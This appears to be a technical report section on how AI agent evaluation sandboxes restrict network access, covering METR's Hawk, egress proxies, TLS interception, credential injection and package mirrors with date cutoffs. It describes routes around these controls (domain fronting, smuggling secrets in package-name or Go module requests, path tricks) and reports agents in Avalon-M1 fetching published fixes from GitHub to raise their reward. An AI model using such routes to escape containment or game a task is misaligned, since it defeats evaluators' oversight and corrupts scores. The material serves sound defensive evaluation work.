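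On Hawk's strictest Kata network, the node answers the sandbox's DNS lookups with placeholder addresses, so the virtual machine never receives a real one. A relay carries the machine's connections, including those from programs that ignore the proxy variables, to a proxy on the node that allows only permitted destinations. The virtual machine has no network card, so it can't bypass the proxy by connecting directly.

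Placeholder addresses have side effects. METR describes another type of Hawk sandbox, also without a network card, that gives every ordinary host name a placeholder address, whether or not the host exists. These addresses are reserved, so a program that refuses to contact reserved addresses will refuse every host. The sandbox also accepts a connection before the proxy has reached the real destination, so a port scan reports every port as open. This hardly matters for bug fixing, but it could ruin a hacking task that depends on finding which services are running.

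### The Inspect Kubernetes sandbox and Hawk

UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit for Inspect in August 2025. The toolkit has plug-ins for Docker Compose, Kubernetes and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests. UK AISI uses all three and has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, adopt the toolkit. But UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* notes that the Kubernetes plug-in grew out of the institute's own infrastructure and may need adapting to other clusters. This matters for network rules because some clusters ignore network policies altogether.

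The Kubernetes plug-in has three main network settings. `allowDomains` lists host names, `allowCIDR` lists address ranges, and `allowEntities` lists Cilium's predefined groups. One of those groups, "world", includes every address outside the cluster, so allowing it gives access to the whole internet.

Hawk builds on this plug-in. A task's author usually describes the sandbox in a Docker Compose file, which lists the containers, or "services", that the task needs. Hawk translates the file into Cilium policies, with these effects:

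| Compose setting | Internet access | Access to other services in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | No | None |
| A network marked `internal: true` | No | Only services on the same network |
| No network setting | No, unless another service opens it | All, if the file defines no networks |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Yes, to every domain | All, if the file defines no networks |
| One ordinary bridge network that every service joins | Yes | All |

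The task has this control only at Hawk's standard level. At the strict level, the configuration for the whole set of evaluations determines which hosts a sandbox can reach. If that configuration permits no hosts, Hawk won't start a task whose file requests internet access. It also won't start a task that sets its own DNS server or turns off its network policies. The strict level seems better for shared evaluations, because whoever runs them doesn't have to read every task's file to know what the agents can reach.

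Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox rather than to individual services, and only services with `network_mode: none` stay offline. This is a problem for a hacking task in which the agent needs both internet access and a vulnerable web server to attack. If the task's author sets `network_mode: bridge` on the agent's container, Hawk rejects the file unless the server has a network setting too. Setting the server to `none` would cut it off from the agent, while `bridge` would let the agent attack it but also give it internet access. Hawk also rejects a file that opens the internet for one service while another is only on an internal network, because it can't keep the second service offline.

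The setting `none` also cuts a service off from the cluster's DNS and from the other services, which makes it suitable for the hidden tests. The harness can still reach the tests through its management channel. A standard sandbox with no configuration can reach the cluster's DNS server. An agent may be able to send data out this way, depending on which names the server will forward.

Some of Hawk's blocks apply whatever the task's file contains:

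- **Cloud credentials.** Sandboxes can't reach Amazon's metadata address, 169.254.169.254, or 169.254.170.23, which serves credentials to pods.
- **Internal infrastructure.** A cluster-wide policy denies access to the main private subnet and to certain internal node and pod networks.
- **Other samples.** A sample is one run of one task, and its sandbox can't contact another sample's sandbox.

METR cautions that the shared part of the cluster where the sandboxes run is not itself a boundary, so only the rules on outgoing traffic separate one sample from another. All outbound traffic leaves through one shared public address, so a site that blocks one agent for bad behavior may also block every other evaluation on that deployment.

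These guarantees apply only to Hawk's Kubernetes setup. When a researcher runs the same Compose file locally, Docker applies its own network rules and not Hawk's standing blocks. METR tells users of other sandbox providers, such as Modal, to verify the isolation themselves.

Even on Kubernetes, the network rules are only as secure as the node that enforces them. At the standard level, a sandbox usually runs as an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel would control everything on the node, including the packet filter. The strict level normally adds a boundary, either a virtual machine or gVisor, which handles the sandbox's system calls in a separate program. Services that need a GPU are an exception because none of Hawk's hardened options can provide one. If an operator permits such a service at the strict level, it runs as an ordinary container,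 and METR suggests compensating in other ways, such as cutting off internet access.

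## How does a proxy decide which requests may leave?

An egress proxy can filter requests by host name alone, or it can decrypt them and check the method and path too. Filtering by host name is simpler and breaks fewer programs, but it can't tell whether a request is copying a project from GitHub or publishing one there. Both approaches depend on network rules that force the sandbox's traffic through the proxy.

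### One HTTPS request through the proxy

When pip needs a page from pypi.org and the sandbox's proxy variables hold the proxy's address, pip connects to the proxy and sends `CONNECT pypi.org:443`, which asks for a tunnel to that server. According to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, this request names only a host and a port. If the proxy agrees, it connects to the server, replies with a success code and then forwards data in both directions without interpreting it. pip sets up its encrypted session with PyPI through the tunnel.

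A host-level proxy decides whether to allow a connection before pip requests a page. It can read the host, the port and the site name in the opening TLS message (the SNI field), but not the path, method or contents of the request.

The port matters because a tunnel can carry more than web traffic. MDN recommends restricting tunnels to known ports or a list of safe targets, since people can abuse a loosely configured proxy, for example to relay spam email. Tracekit Box, the sandbox described by Ghosh, allows a tunnel without TLS only if the allowlist entry includes the port. It also refuses tunnels to port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web traffic, so programs have to send that traffic to the proxy in a form it can read.

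### Does the permitted name lead to the right place?

A permitted name can resolve to an internal address, and a tunnel opened for one site can carry a TLS session meant for another. For a name on the allowlist, Ghosh's proxy checks for both problems in this order:

1. It looks up the name once, outside the sandbox.
2. It refuses the connection if the address is private, belongs to the host machine or leads to a cloud metadata service.
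3. It asks a separate policy checker to approve and record the connection.
4. It connects to the exact address it checked.
5. It reads the opening TLS message and continues only if the SNI matches the host in the `CONNECT` request.

The proxy forwards nothing from the tunnel until the last check succeeds. It also refuses encrypted opening messages, because it can't read the name it needs to compare.

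The address check is difficult because one address can be written in several forms. An IPv4 address can appear inside an IPv6 address, so the proxy unwraps it before checking. One flaw Ghosh found by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs) was that an operator's block on a range of IPv6 addresses didn't cover the IPv4 addresses embedded in it. Ghosh fixed this flaw, but a gap remains on many cloud machines, where the public address doesn't appear on any network interface. The proxy can't recognise that address as the host's own unless the operator supplies it.

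Claude Code, which can run its agent's commands in a sandbox on a developer's computer, has a looser check. Until Anthropic added it in version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. The proxy now refuses names that resolve only to loopback, link-local or the computer's own addresses, but it can still connect to an allowed company host name that resolves to a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8. This suits a developer who needs the company's internal sites, but it is too permissive for an evaluation in which the neighbouring private network is off limits.

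Checking that the SNI matches the `CONNECT` host doesn't prevent domain fronting, described in the previous section, because an agent can put the same permitted name in both and a different name inside the encrypted request. Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect TLS by default, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

### An allowed domain opens the whole service

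SplitBench grades coding agents and keeps the expected answers out of any environment they control. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench's network policy, an example of host-level filtering. Each task declares one list of permitted domains. The agent's environment has at most two ways out, the proxy and a separate relay for calls to the model. Firewall rules on the host machine stop both from reaching that machine or private addresses, even if an agent takes over the proxy or relay.

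SplitBench's proxy rejects a request to a permitted name if the name resolves to an internal address or the TLS name points to a different host. These two checks don't prevent domain fronting, so Houlamy and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that an allowed name cannot hide another destination.

The proxy used by Houlamy and colleagues can check a connection's destination but not its contents, so allowing a domain gives access to the whole service. If a task needs one library from a site, the policy has to permit the entire site. The agent can then read a published solution there, leave data for a later run or attack the service itself. Houlamy and colleagues exclude this kind of misuse from the system's security guarantees. When a permitted domain makes the answer available, they require the person or agent adapting the task to record this as a limitation.

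Request-level filtering would narrow the gap. Houlamy and colleagues list it as future work, with the drawback that the proxy would have to inspect encrypted traffic.

### Decrypting the traffic

With TLS interception, the proxy answers in PyPI's place when pip starts the encrypted session after its `CONNECT` request. The proxy presents a certificate for pypi.org signed by its own certificate authority, an issuer whose signature programs use to check that a certificate is genuine. pip accepts the certificate because the evaluator has already configured the sandbox's programs to trust that authority. The proxy decrypts the request, a `GET` for `/simple/requests/`, and checks the host, method and path against its rules. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to PyPI, verifies PyPI's real certificate and passes the request on.

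Rules can also consider a request's content. AgentBouncer, by Joos and Pradel, treats the HTTP method as an operation and the URL as the resource it acts on, much like a request to read or write a file. It also checks the request body, which matters when a permitted upload address could receive either a harmless report or a stolen password.

*Connection Escrow* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' connections, lists the drawbacks of interception: the proxy holds a signing key and sees all the plaintext, and the program no longer has an encrypted session with the real server. The loss of privacy seems minor in an evaluation, where the traffic comes from the evaluator's own test. The more serious concern is that the proxy must now interpret requests written by an agent that may be trying to confuse it.

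Ghosh fuzzed Tracekit Box and found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious involved a request sent through a tunnel to a permitted host. An unusual form of web address passed the proxy's destination check, and the proxy then added a real secret and forwarded the request in a form that some servers would have routed to a different site. Ghosh fixed all nine flaws but hasn't yet tested the system against a capable agent trying to get out.

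To limit its exposure, Tracekit Box by default decrypts traffic only for hosts to which the operator has assigned a secret, and its certificate authority is valid only for those hosts. The operator can have it decrypt traffic to every allowed host, but programs that accept only a site's own certificate then stop working.

*Connection Escrow* proposes a way to read requests without interception. A small program in the kernel watches the function an application's TLS library uses to send data, and copies up to 16 KiB of each write before encryption. If no readable data arrives in time, the system denies the connection. The application still checks the real server's certificate, which avoids certificate problems. However, the method works only with TLS code that the system can watch. Go programs need a separate version because each contains its own copy of the TLS code.

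### Hawk's rules for ordinary hosts

Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, intercepts TLS at its strict isolation level. It normally runs a proxy for each sample, outside the sandbox, whenever the evaluation's configuration names particular hosts. (Two of the Kata networks have a different proxy, discussed below.)

Hawk's simplest setting is `allow_domains`, a list of exact host names, so listing example.com doesn't permit api.example.com. Hawk rejects wildcards, numeric addresses, names without a dot, and names in punycode, an encoding for non-English characters.

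The proxy allows only three HTTP methods for hosts on this list: `GET`, which asks for a page or file; `HEAD`, which asks for information about it; and `OPTIONS`, which asks what the server supports. The request body can be at most one byte long, so an agent can't attach a file to a `GET`. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional restriction to the same three methods in Codex, its coding agent.

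A strict read-only rule would break `git clone`, because git uses `POST`, a method normally associated with sending data, to request parts of a project. Hawk makes an exception for github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org. To clone a project, git first sends a `GET` to a path ending in `info/refs`, which returns a list of branches and versions. It then sends a `POST` to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, and the server returns the files. A push sends its `POST` to `git-receive-pack` instead. Hawk allows the `POST` for a clone or fetch and refuses the one for a push. A host-level proxy couldn't apply this rule, because fetches and pushes use the same host and port.

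The exception doesn't cover other git hosts or Git LFS, an extension for storing large files. An evaluator who needs either must write a separate rule.

### Ordered rules for everything else

The separate rules go under `allow_requests`. Each names a host and can also specify methods, paths and a credential. Hawk checks these rules in order, before `allow_domains`, and applies the first one that matches.

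METR gives an example configuration that permits Python package downloads, one organization's projects on GitHub and that organization's models on Hugging Face. The organization's placeholder name is `my-org`. Here is how the configuration would treat several requests:

| Request from the sandbox | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `GET` a package page on pypi.org | Allowed | The host is in `allow_domains` |
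| `POST` data to pypi.org | Refused | Listed hosts are read-only |
| Clone a `my-org` project from GitHub | Allowed | A rule permits both paths that a clone uses |
| Push to the same project | Refused | The rule omits the path that receives a push |
| Clone another organization's project | Refused | No rule matches, and github.com isn't in `allow_domains` |
| Download a `my-org` model from Hugging Face | Allowed, with a token added | A rule permits the path and names a credential |

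These rules only add permissions, so the proxy still checks a request that matches none of them against the `allow_domains` list. Adding github.com to that list would be enough to undo the restriction, because the sandbox could again clone any public project, including the one that contains the answer.

Path rules also depend on the proxy and the server interpreting a request the same way. Otherwise, the proxy could approve one request while the server carries out another. For example, an agent could request `/my-org/../other-org/tool`, which begins with the permitted name but leads to another organization because `..` means "go up one level". Hawk resolves such segments before matching and forwards the cleaned-up path. It also decodes ordinary characters written as percent codes, and converts backslashes and doubled slashes. Some servers let a header override the method, path or host in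 a request, so Hawk removes headers such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override` and `X-Original-URL`.

An evaluator can open the whole internet with `allow_domains: ["*"]`. In a gVisor sandbox, Hawk then runs no proxy, so it doesn't restrict request methods or log requests. In a Nitro sandbox, another type of virtual machine, a proxy still records each connection's host, port and size, but it doesn't decrypt the traffic.

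Hawk refuses `allow_requests` rules on the two Kata networks that METR calls "lockdown" and "peer". METR says these networks don't stop an agent from sending data to an allowed host, for example by uploading it to a package index. They still block pushes to GitHub. The lockdown network, whose virtual machine has no network card, is harder to bypass than Hawk's ordinary proxy, but it lets the agent do more with an allowed host.

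### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

Some tasks need access to a private project or model. If the evaluator puts the access token in the sandbox, the agent can read it and use it for other purposes. A decrypting proxy can instead add the token after the request leaves the sandbox.

In the Hugging Face example above, the sandbox sends an ordinary request. METR's proxy adds the token in the `Authorization` header, replacing anything the sandbox put there, and forwards the request. It also removes cookies from the request and the reply, so the agent can't use a logged-in session later. For a private GitLab project, METR recommends a token that can only read repositories, with rules for only the two paths that a clone needs.

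METR describes two limits of this rule. First, if a permitted page repeats the headers it receives, the agent can read the token in the reply, so whoever writes the rule must choose the permitted paths carefully. Second, the rule restricts which paths the agent can reach but not which account it uses. An agent with its own Hugging Face key could send it in another header or in the query (the part of a web address after the question mark) and use a different account on the permitted paths.

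Tracekit Box handles the first limit better. The sandbox gets a random placeholder instead of the secret, and the proxy swaps in the real value only in a chosen header and for chosen hosts. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also searches replies for the real value, including encoded forms such as base64, and removes it before the agent can see it.

Claude Code can mask credentials in a similar way, but only with an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt TLS. According to Anthropic, without that setting the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the real credential stays safe.

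### What a read-only request can still carry out

Allowing only read requests to a host doesn't stop data from leaving. As METR cautions, an agent can still put data in a path, query or header, and Hawk's method rule doesn't control how a host responds to a `GET`. For example, an agent can send out a password by requesting a package with that name from PyPI. PyPI returns an error because it has no such package, but the password has already left the sandbox.

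The harm depends on who can read the request or where the host passes it. PyPI's operator is unlikely to help an agent steal passwords. But Ghosh points out that the public module proxy for Go, a programming language, fetches libraries from whatever host a module path names. An agent that can reach the proxy can therefore put data in a path that leads to a server of its choosing. This is another case of transitive access, because the sandbox sends only ordinary read requests to a permitted host, yet the data reaches a forbidden one.

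Tighter path rules leave an agent less room to put messages in request paths. An evaluator who knows which packages a task needs can permit only their exact paths, but an agent that legitimately needs another package then can't install it. Request bodies are easier to control than paths because downloads rarely need a body. Hawk's default therefore prevents bulk uploads well, but is much weaker at stopping an agent from sending out a password or a short test answer.

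### Avalon-M1 can also deny requests

Some tasks need almost all of a registry but must not reach one project in it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy built for this in *Avalon-M1*. They trained groups of agents on 147 types of task, mostly to study how agents work together, and the agents kept finding ways to obtain answers.

In one audit of the OpenSWE coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub after the solutions had been removed from local version history. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The sessions may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the lookups contributed, but it is large enough to make them a serious problem for training. Zarov and colleagues couldn't always switch off the network, because setting up a task might require cloning projects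 and installing software.

Each sandbox gets an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. Those rules are followed by presets for common sources, including PyPI, npm, Ubuntu packages, Go modules, Rust packages and Hugging Face's file servers. A final default rule denies all other requests.

The order of the rules matters for Go tasks from SWE-rebench V2, a collection of coding problems. Go's module proxy can supply any later commit of a public project, even one without an official release, so an agent allowed to use it can download the fix it is meant to write. Copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same versions. Zarov and colleagues therefore put rules denying the project and its copies before the preset that permits Go modules. If the preset came first, the egress proxy would allow the request before reaching the denials. For machine-learning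 tasks, the policy permits PyPI and model downloads but blocks datasets on Hugging Face.

Deny rules require the evaluator to know every path to the answer, because a copy under an unfamiliar name can get through. Hawk's narrower permissions avoid this problem when a task needs only a few paths, while Avalon-M1's approach suits a task that may need any of thousands of libraries.

Two features make the policies easier to get right. When the proxy refuses a request, it returns an HTTP 403 error with a reason, so the program fails at once instead of waiting for a reply. Evaluators can also run a policy in audit mode, which logs the requests it would deny without blocking them. A trial run can show, for example, that an installer needs an unexpected host. Audit mode gives no protection, so it suits testing a policy better than scoring an agent.

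### Changing the policy before the agent starts

Setup often needs broader network access than the agent. For example, a setup script may have to clone the project from GitHub, even though the agent must not reach GitHub. In Zarov and colleagues' system, setup runs under one policy, and the environment switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command.

When the policy changes, the Avalon-M1 proxy closes every connection made under the old policy, including those waiting for a reply, and checks each new request against the new rules. If it checked only new connections, a program left running in the background after setup could keep using a tunnel to a host that the new policy forbids. The command that changes the policy returns only after the old connections are closed and the new rules are in force, so the environment can wait for it before starting the agent.

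The switch doesn't remove anything that setup has already downloaded, such as the project's later history.

### What stops working behind a proxy

Filtering by request can block a program that is doing nothing wrong. METR documents many such cases in Hawk. Some programs ignore the proxy settings, as the previous section described, and others fail for less obvious reasons:

| Program or connection | What happens with Hawk's proxy |
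|---|---|
| Web browsers | They use their own list of trusted authorities, so HTTPS sites fail |
| Node.js before versions 22.21 and 24.5 | It ignores the proxy settings, except that `fetch` uses them from 24.0 |
| `fetch` in Node.js 22 and 24 | It can't load unencrypted pages, because it asks for a tunnel to port 80 |
| The `wget` in Alpine Linux | It can't download over HTTPS, so METR recommends `curl` |
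| WebSockets, HTTP/2 and gRPC | The proxy doesn't support them |
| A program that accepts only a specific certificate | It rejects the proxy's certificate |
| A server that requires a certificate from the client | The connection fails |
| A site reachable only over IPv6 | The proxy returns an error |

These failures can distort a score. An agent repairing a web application might need a browser to test it, or a task might use gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call one another. If the proxy makes either one fail, a low score is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

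The proxy's certificate authority has to be installed in several places because programs keep different lists of the authorities they trust. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding it to the operating system's list and those of individual programming languages, then configuring common package managers to use it. Programs with independent lists needed extra work, and programs with strict certificate pinning, which accept only a particular certificate, remained incompatible.

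Hawk instead sets environment variables that point to a file containing only its proxy's certificate authority. This can break connections inside the sandbox. For example, a task may include its own HTTPS server, with a certificate that the task's image was built to trust. Python's `requests` library reads only Hawk's file, so it rejects that certificate unless the program specifies the image's original list of trusted authorities for that connection.

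Some failures look like ordinary network faults. Hawk's proxy cuts off certain downloads if the program stops reading for 10 seconds near the end. When the proxy refuses a large upload, a program that sends everything before reading the reply may take 10 to 20 seconds to fail. A refusal message therefore doesn't always produce the quick failure that Zarov and colleagues wanted.

Hugging Face, like PyPI, serves files from different hosts than its pages. Besides the main site, a download may need us.aws.cdn.hf.co and cas-server.xethub.hf.co, and Hawk requires the evaluator to list each one. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. Codex offers preset lists to make this easier, but its list for common dependencies includes source-control sites as well as package registries. That is convenient for ordinary programming, but an evaluator who copied the list could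 give the agent access to the published fix.

Host-level filtering avoids most of the certificate problems, and the available evidence suggests that it need not lower scores much. Houlamy and colleagues ran two models on 180 tasks, twice in the original environments and twice in SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 121 and 120 tasks in the original environments, and 118 and 125 in SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol, with one task excluded, solved 142 both times in the original environments, and 140 and 134 in SplitBench. SplitBench also turned off the model providers' web search and discarded software installed outside the task's files, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy. Its proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so the results also don't show how much TLS interception would lower scores.

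## How do package mirrors supply software without open internet access?

A package mirror is a server, run by the evaluator, that replaces a public registry such as PyPI or npm. The installer in the sandbox works as usual, but the sandbox needs no route to the public registry. The evaluator can also put the packages in the sandbox before the run, which requires no server. The choice affects both which package versions a task runs with and what the sandbox can reach.

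### How an installer chooses versions

When an agent runs `pip install`, pip has to find a set of package versions that work together, a process called dependency resolution. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* describes two components. The finder reads the registry's index and lists a package's versions, newest first. The resolver tries the newest one, reads which other packages it needs and repeats this for each of them. pip often has to download a package before it can read its requirements, and if the package comes only as source code, pip has to build it too.

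If two chosen versions conflict, the resolver backtracks by discarding one and trying an older version. pip's *Dependency Resolution* gives an example with invented packages in which pip downloads eleven versions of one package while looking for one that is compatible with the rest. If no combination works, pip stops with an error. An install from a mirror that holds only the newest version of each package can fail where an install from PyPI would succeed, because the resolver has no older version to try.

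The same requirements can also have several valid solutions. Astral's *Resolution*, part of the documentation for another Python installer, uv, describes a case where either of two packages can be at its newest version, but not both. Resolution algorithms may differ in which solution they choose. An evaluator who wants identical environments therefore has to use the same installer every time or record the result in a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package.

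After downloading a file, pip checks it against its hash. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a hash supplied by the index reveals a damaged download but doesn't guard against tampering, since whoever replaces a file on the server could replace its hash too. A project can store its own hashes, but pip then requires an exact version and a stored hash for every dependency. This works for a fixed environment but not for a package that an agent decides to add during the run, because nobody has recorded a hash for it.

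### Four ways to supply the packages

| Method | What the evaluator must know in advance | What can break | Contact with the public registry during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built into the image | Every package the task needs | An agent can't add a package that nobody anticipated | None |
| Local folder of files | Every package an agent might choose, and the sandbox's platform | Dependencies are missing, or files don't suit the platform | None |
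| Frozen snapshot | The date, and which packages to copy | Later releases and packages outside the copy are unavailable | None |
| Pull-through cache | Nothing about the packages | Versions change between runs, and new requests fail if the registry is down | Yes, when the cache lacks a package |

The first method installs everything in advance, while the builder can use the internet freely. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks from recent bug reports. For each task, an AI agent sets up the project in a container, searching the web if it gets stuck. A second agent runs the project's tests. Once they pass, the system saves the container as that task's image.

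*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on training coding agents without containers, applies the same idea to a Python virtual environment, a directory with its own set of packages. The system installs a task's dependencies once, stores the directory and copies it into each sandbox. The copy must keep the same directory structure because many paths inside it are hard-coded. The environment also links to a shared Python installation, so the system must mount that installation in every sandbox.

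A local folder of packages leaves the agent some choice about what to install. pip's *Repeatable Installs* explains how the command `pip wheel` gathers a project's dependencies in one directory and does any compiling in advance. `--no-index` stops pip from consulting a registry, and `--find-links` directs it to the folder instead. The compiled files usually work only on one operating system and type of processor. If the folder holds source code instead, pip also needs the tool that builds it, which may not be among the project's listed dependencies.

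A snapshot or a cache runs on a server, so it can offer far more packages than a folder, whose files have to fit in every sandbox. The installer uses either one as it would use PyPI, but the two differ most when a task is old.

### An invented example: one old task, three sets of versions

All the names, versions and dates in this example are invented. A benchmark task uses a project as it stood at a commit on March 10, 2024. The project requires `gridframe` 1.5 or later and any version of `plotlet`, and both of those need `numbase`. The registry has these releases:

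| Package | Upload date | Version of `numbase` it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `gridframe` 1.8 | November 12, 2023 | 1.2 or later, but before 2.0 |
| `gridframe` 2.0 | June 3, 2024 | 2.0 or later |
| `plotlet` 3.1 | January 20, 2024 | 1.2 or later |
| `plotlet` 3.2 | August 15, 2024 | 1.2 or later, but before 2.2 |
| `numbase` 1.6 | February 5, 2024 | — |
| `numbase` 2.0 | May 1, 2024 | — |
| `numbase` 2.1 | February 14, 2025 | — |
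| `numbase` 2.2 | October 9, 2025 | — |

The same install command gives a different result depending on the index and the day:

| Package | Live index, July 1, 2024 | Live index, December 1, 2026 | Snapshot of March 10, 2024, on any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gridframe` | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| `plotlet` | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| `numbase` | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

In December 2026 the installer installs the newest `gridframe` and `plotlet`, but it installs `numbase` 2.1 because `plotlet` 3.2 requires a version before 2.2. The snapshot contains only one version of each package, and its three versions are compatible with each other.

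Suppose `gridframe` 2.0 removed a function that the project calls. With either live index, some of the project's tests fail before the agent starts, and the agent has to adapt the project to the new `gridframe` as well as fix the bug. An agent tested in May 2024 would have received `gridframe` 1.8 and had an easier task. Both scores would appear under the same benchmark name, but the difference between them could reflect the package versions instead of the agents. With the snapshot, both agents get the same versions.

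A lockfile from March 2024 would also pin these three versions, even with a live index. But it wouldn't cover packages that the agent adds later, so the installer would choose current versions of those.

Real projects often break when their dependencies change. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita et al., 2026) ran the tests of Python projects from GitHub twice, once with dependencies from the date of the project's commit and once with dependencies from July 31, 2025. Of the projects that passed with the old dependencies, 36.8% had at least one failing test with the new ones. In one project, the later date meant that the data-analysis library pandas went from version 1.3.5 to 2.3.1 and the numerical library numpy from 1.21.6 to 2.3.2. The project's code then failed, partly because it used the pandas function `append`, which a human annotator replaced with `concat`.

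The 36.8% failure rate somewhat overstates the problem for an evaluator who keeps the rest of the sandbox fixed, because the new environments could also have a newer version of Python, and some of the failures were timeouts or faults inside other people's packages. But even half that rate would be far too high for a benchmark whose scores people compare across months.

### Setting the date and enforcing it

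The natural date for a snapshot is the time of the task's starting commit. Zhang and colleagues use this date when building their images and report that it made setup succeed much more often. Willison, in *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, describes a similar practice in an ordinary software project, whose tests read the date of the latest commit and pass it to uv as a cutoff.

A benchmark with tasks from many dates needs a separate package cutoff date for each task. If it used a single snapshot from the end of the period, agents working on older tasks could install later releases, including one that contains the answer.

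Both Microsoft's system and TimeMachine-bench apply the cutoff with a proxy between the installer and PyPI. TimeMachine-bench uses an existing tool called pypi-timemachine, which removes releases made after the cutoff from the index before the installer reads it. pip then resolves dependencies normally, as if it were running on the earlier date. This gives an evaluator the same package versions as a snapshot without copying the registry. However, the tool filters PyPI's live index, so unlike a frozen snapshot, it still needs an internet connection.

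Some installers now also offer their own date cutoffs. pip has `--uploaded-prior-to`, which *whats new in pip 26.0*, a post by one of pip's maintainers (ichard26, 2026), recommends for old projects without a lockfile. uv has `--exclude-newer`, and npm's *Config* describes an equivalent setting, `before`. These options are convenient when an evaluator builds an image, but they don't restrict an agent that runs the installer, because the agent can leave the option out. To enforce a cutoff during a run, the evaluator has to apply it at the mirror and block every other route to the registry.

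The cutoffs also have details that can change the result:

- **The day itself.** According to ichard26, pip excludes everything uploaded on the chosen day, while uv includes that day. Both use the computer's local time zone unless the evaluator specifies one, so it is safer to give a full time and zone.
- **Files added later.** Astral explains that uv compares the upload time of each file, not the release date of the version. If a maintainer adds a file for another platform to an old release, an earlier cutoff hides that file.
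- **Packages from elsewhere.** uv's cutoff doesn't apply to packages that it installs directly from a git repository, and pip's doesn't apply to local files.
- **Nothing old enough.** npm stops with an error if no version of a dependency existed by the chosen date.

A cutoff may also fail because of the mirror. pip and uv need an index that gives upload times, and some mirrors don't pass them on. *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* (Choy, 2026), a help page from the software company JFrog, describes this problem in the company's package server, Artifactory. With versions before 7.132, the installers may report an error or silently skip the cutoff. Newer versions supply upload times only after an administrator turns on a setting.

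An error is the much better outcome, and the installers' developers intended it. The GitHub design notes for pip's option specify that pip should fail immediately if upload times are missing, and uv by default treats a file without one as unavailable. Choy's warning suggests that this doesn't always happen, so an evaluator should try to install a package with a known later release and check which version is installed.

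### Versions that disappear from the registry

A date filter can hide new releases but can't restore deleted ones. This is a serious problem for security benchmarks, which need the versions that maintainers have most reason to remove.

In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in npm packages for testing tools that find or repair such flaws. They started with 1,738 published security advisories and excluded 37 because the vulnerable version, or the whole package, was no longer on npm. Another five named versions that were still on npm but would no longer install. These losses are only about 2% of the advisories, but an evaluator cannot test a version that is missing. Of the 947 patches in the benchmark, 41 also failed to install or were no longer available.

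To prevent further losses, x.js has its own npm registry, based on an open-source program called Verdaccio. It works as a pull-through cache when the researchers add an advisory:

1. The researchers install the vulnerable package through Verdaccio.
2. Verdaccio downloads the package and everything it depends on from npm, and keeps a copy of each file.
3. npm writes a lockfile with the exact version of every package it installed.
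4. Anyone who later repeats the test uses that lockfile and the x.js registry, so the installer gets the same versions even if npm has since deleted them.

Step 4 needs the lockfile to keep the installer from choosing other versions, and the registry to supply versions that npm may have removed. The method works only for packages that somebody requested while npm still had them. For the 37 excluded advisories, npm had removed the packages before the registry could save them.

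### A cache keeps its own internet connection

With a frozen snapshot, an agent's sensible plan fails if it depends on a package outside the snapshot, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to skill. A pull-through cache avoids this because it can fetch anything in the public registry. But it is a live service with its own internet connection, and it handles requests that the agent writes. Requests for packages that the cache lacks still reach the registry, so an agent can use package names to send a short message out of the sandbox, just as it can with direct requests to PyPI. A flaw in the cache can be worse, as OpenAI's incident in July 2026 showed.

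An evaluator can let a cache fill up during trial runs and then disconnect it from the internet, leaving a snapshot of the packages that agents actually requested. This is more useful than a list written from memory, although a later model may still request a package that the snapshot doesn't include.

Reflection AI trains and tests its Beam model in sandboxes whose network policy determines how they get packages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives cheating and harmful behavior as reasons to control sandbox traffic, along with the harm that a large number of requests can do to outside services. Beam's main training run included over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, so downloading just one package from PyPI per attempt would have averaged more than 40 downloads a second.

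In Reflection's design, a component handles the packets from each sandbox. For traffic that the policy permits, it opens a new connection of its own rather than forwarding the packets. It refuses all other traffic. The policy can depend on the destination, the protocol, the preceding DNS lookup and, where necessary, the name in the TLS connection. Because this component is separate from the software that isolates the sandbox, the same rules apply whether the sandbox runs under gVisor or in a virtual machine.

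Permitted traffic then travels through a tunnel, labeled with the sandbox's identity, to an egress service that the whole cluster shares. The policy can send registry requests to an internal mirror or to a chosen snapshot. The service stores replies so that many sandboxes can use one download. It also logs each request under the sandbox that made it, so an evaluator can check what a sandbox requested if its score looks suspicious.

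The mirrors and stored replies don't isolate the system completely. Reflection acknowledges that some traffic still reaches external services but doesn't say how much. Training and testing at this scale probably need some outside access, but that access means a sandbox with an internal mirror isn't necessarily offline.

### System packages and model weights

Tasks may need more than Python and npm packages. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, lets agents install packages from live registries through an allowlist proxy. The allowlist covers Python, conda, R, npm, Rust, Go and Ruby packages, as well as Debian and Ubuntu system packages. This suits open-ended research, where nobody can predict every tool an agent will need. Replacing live access with snapshots would require one for each source.

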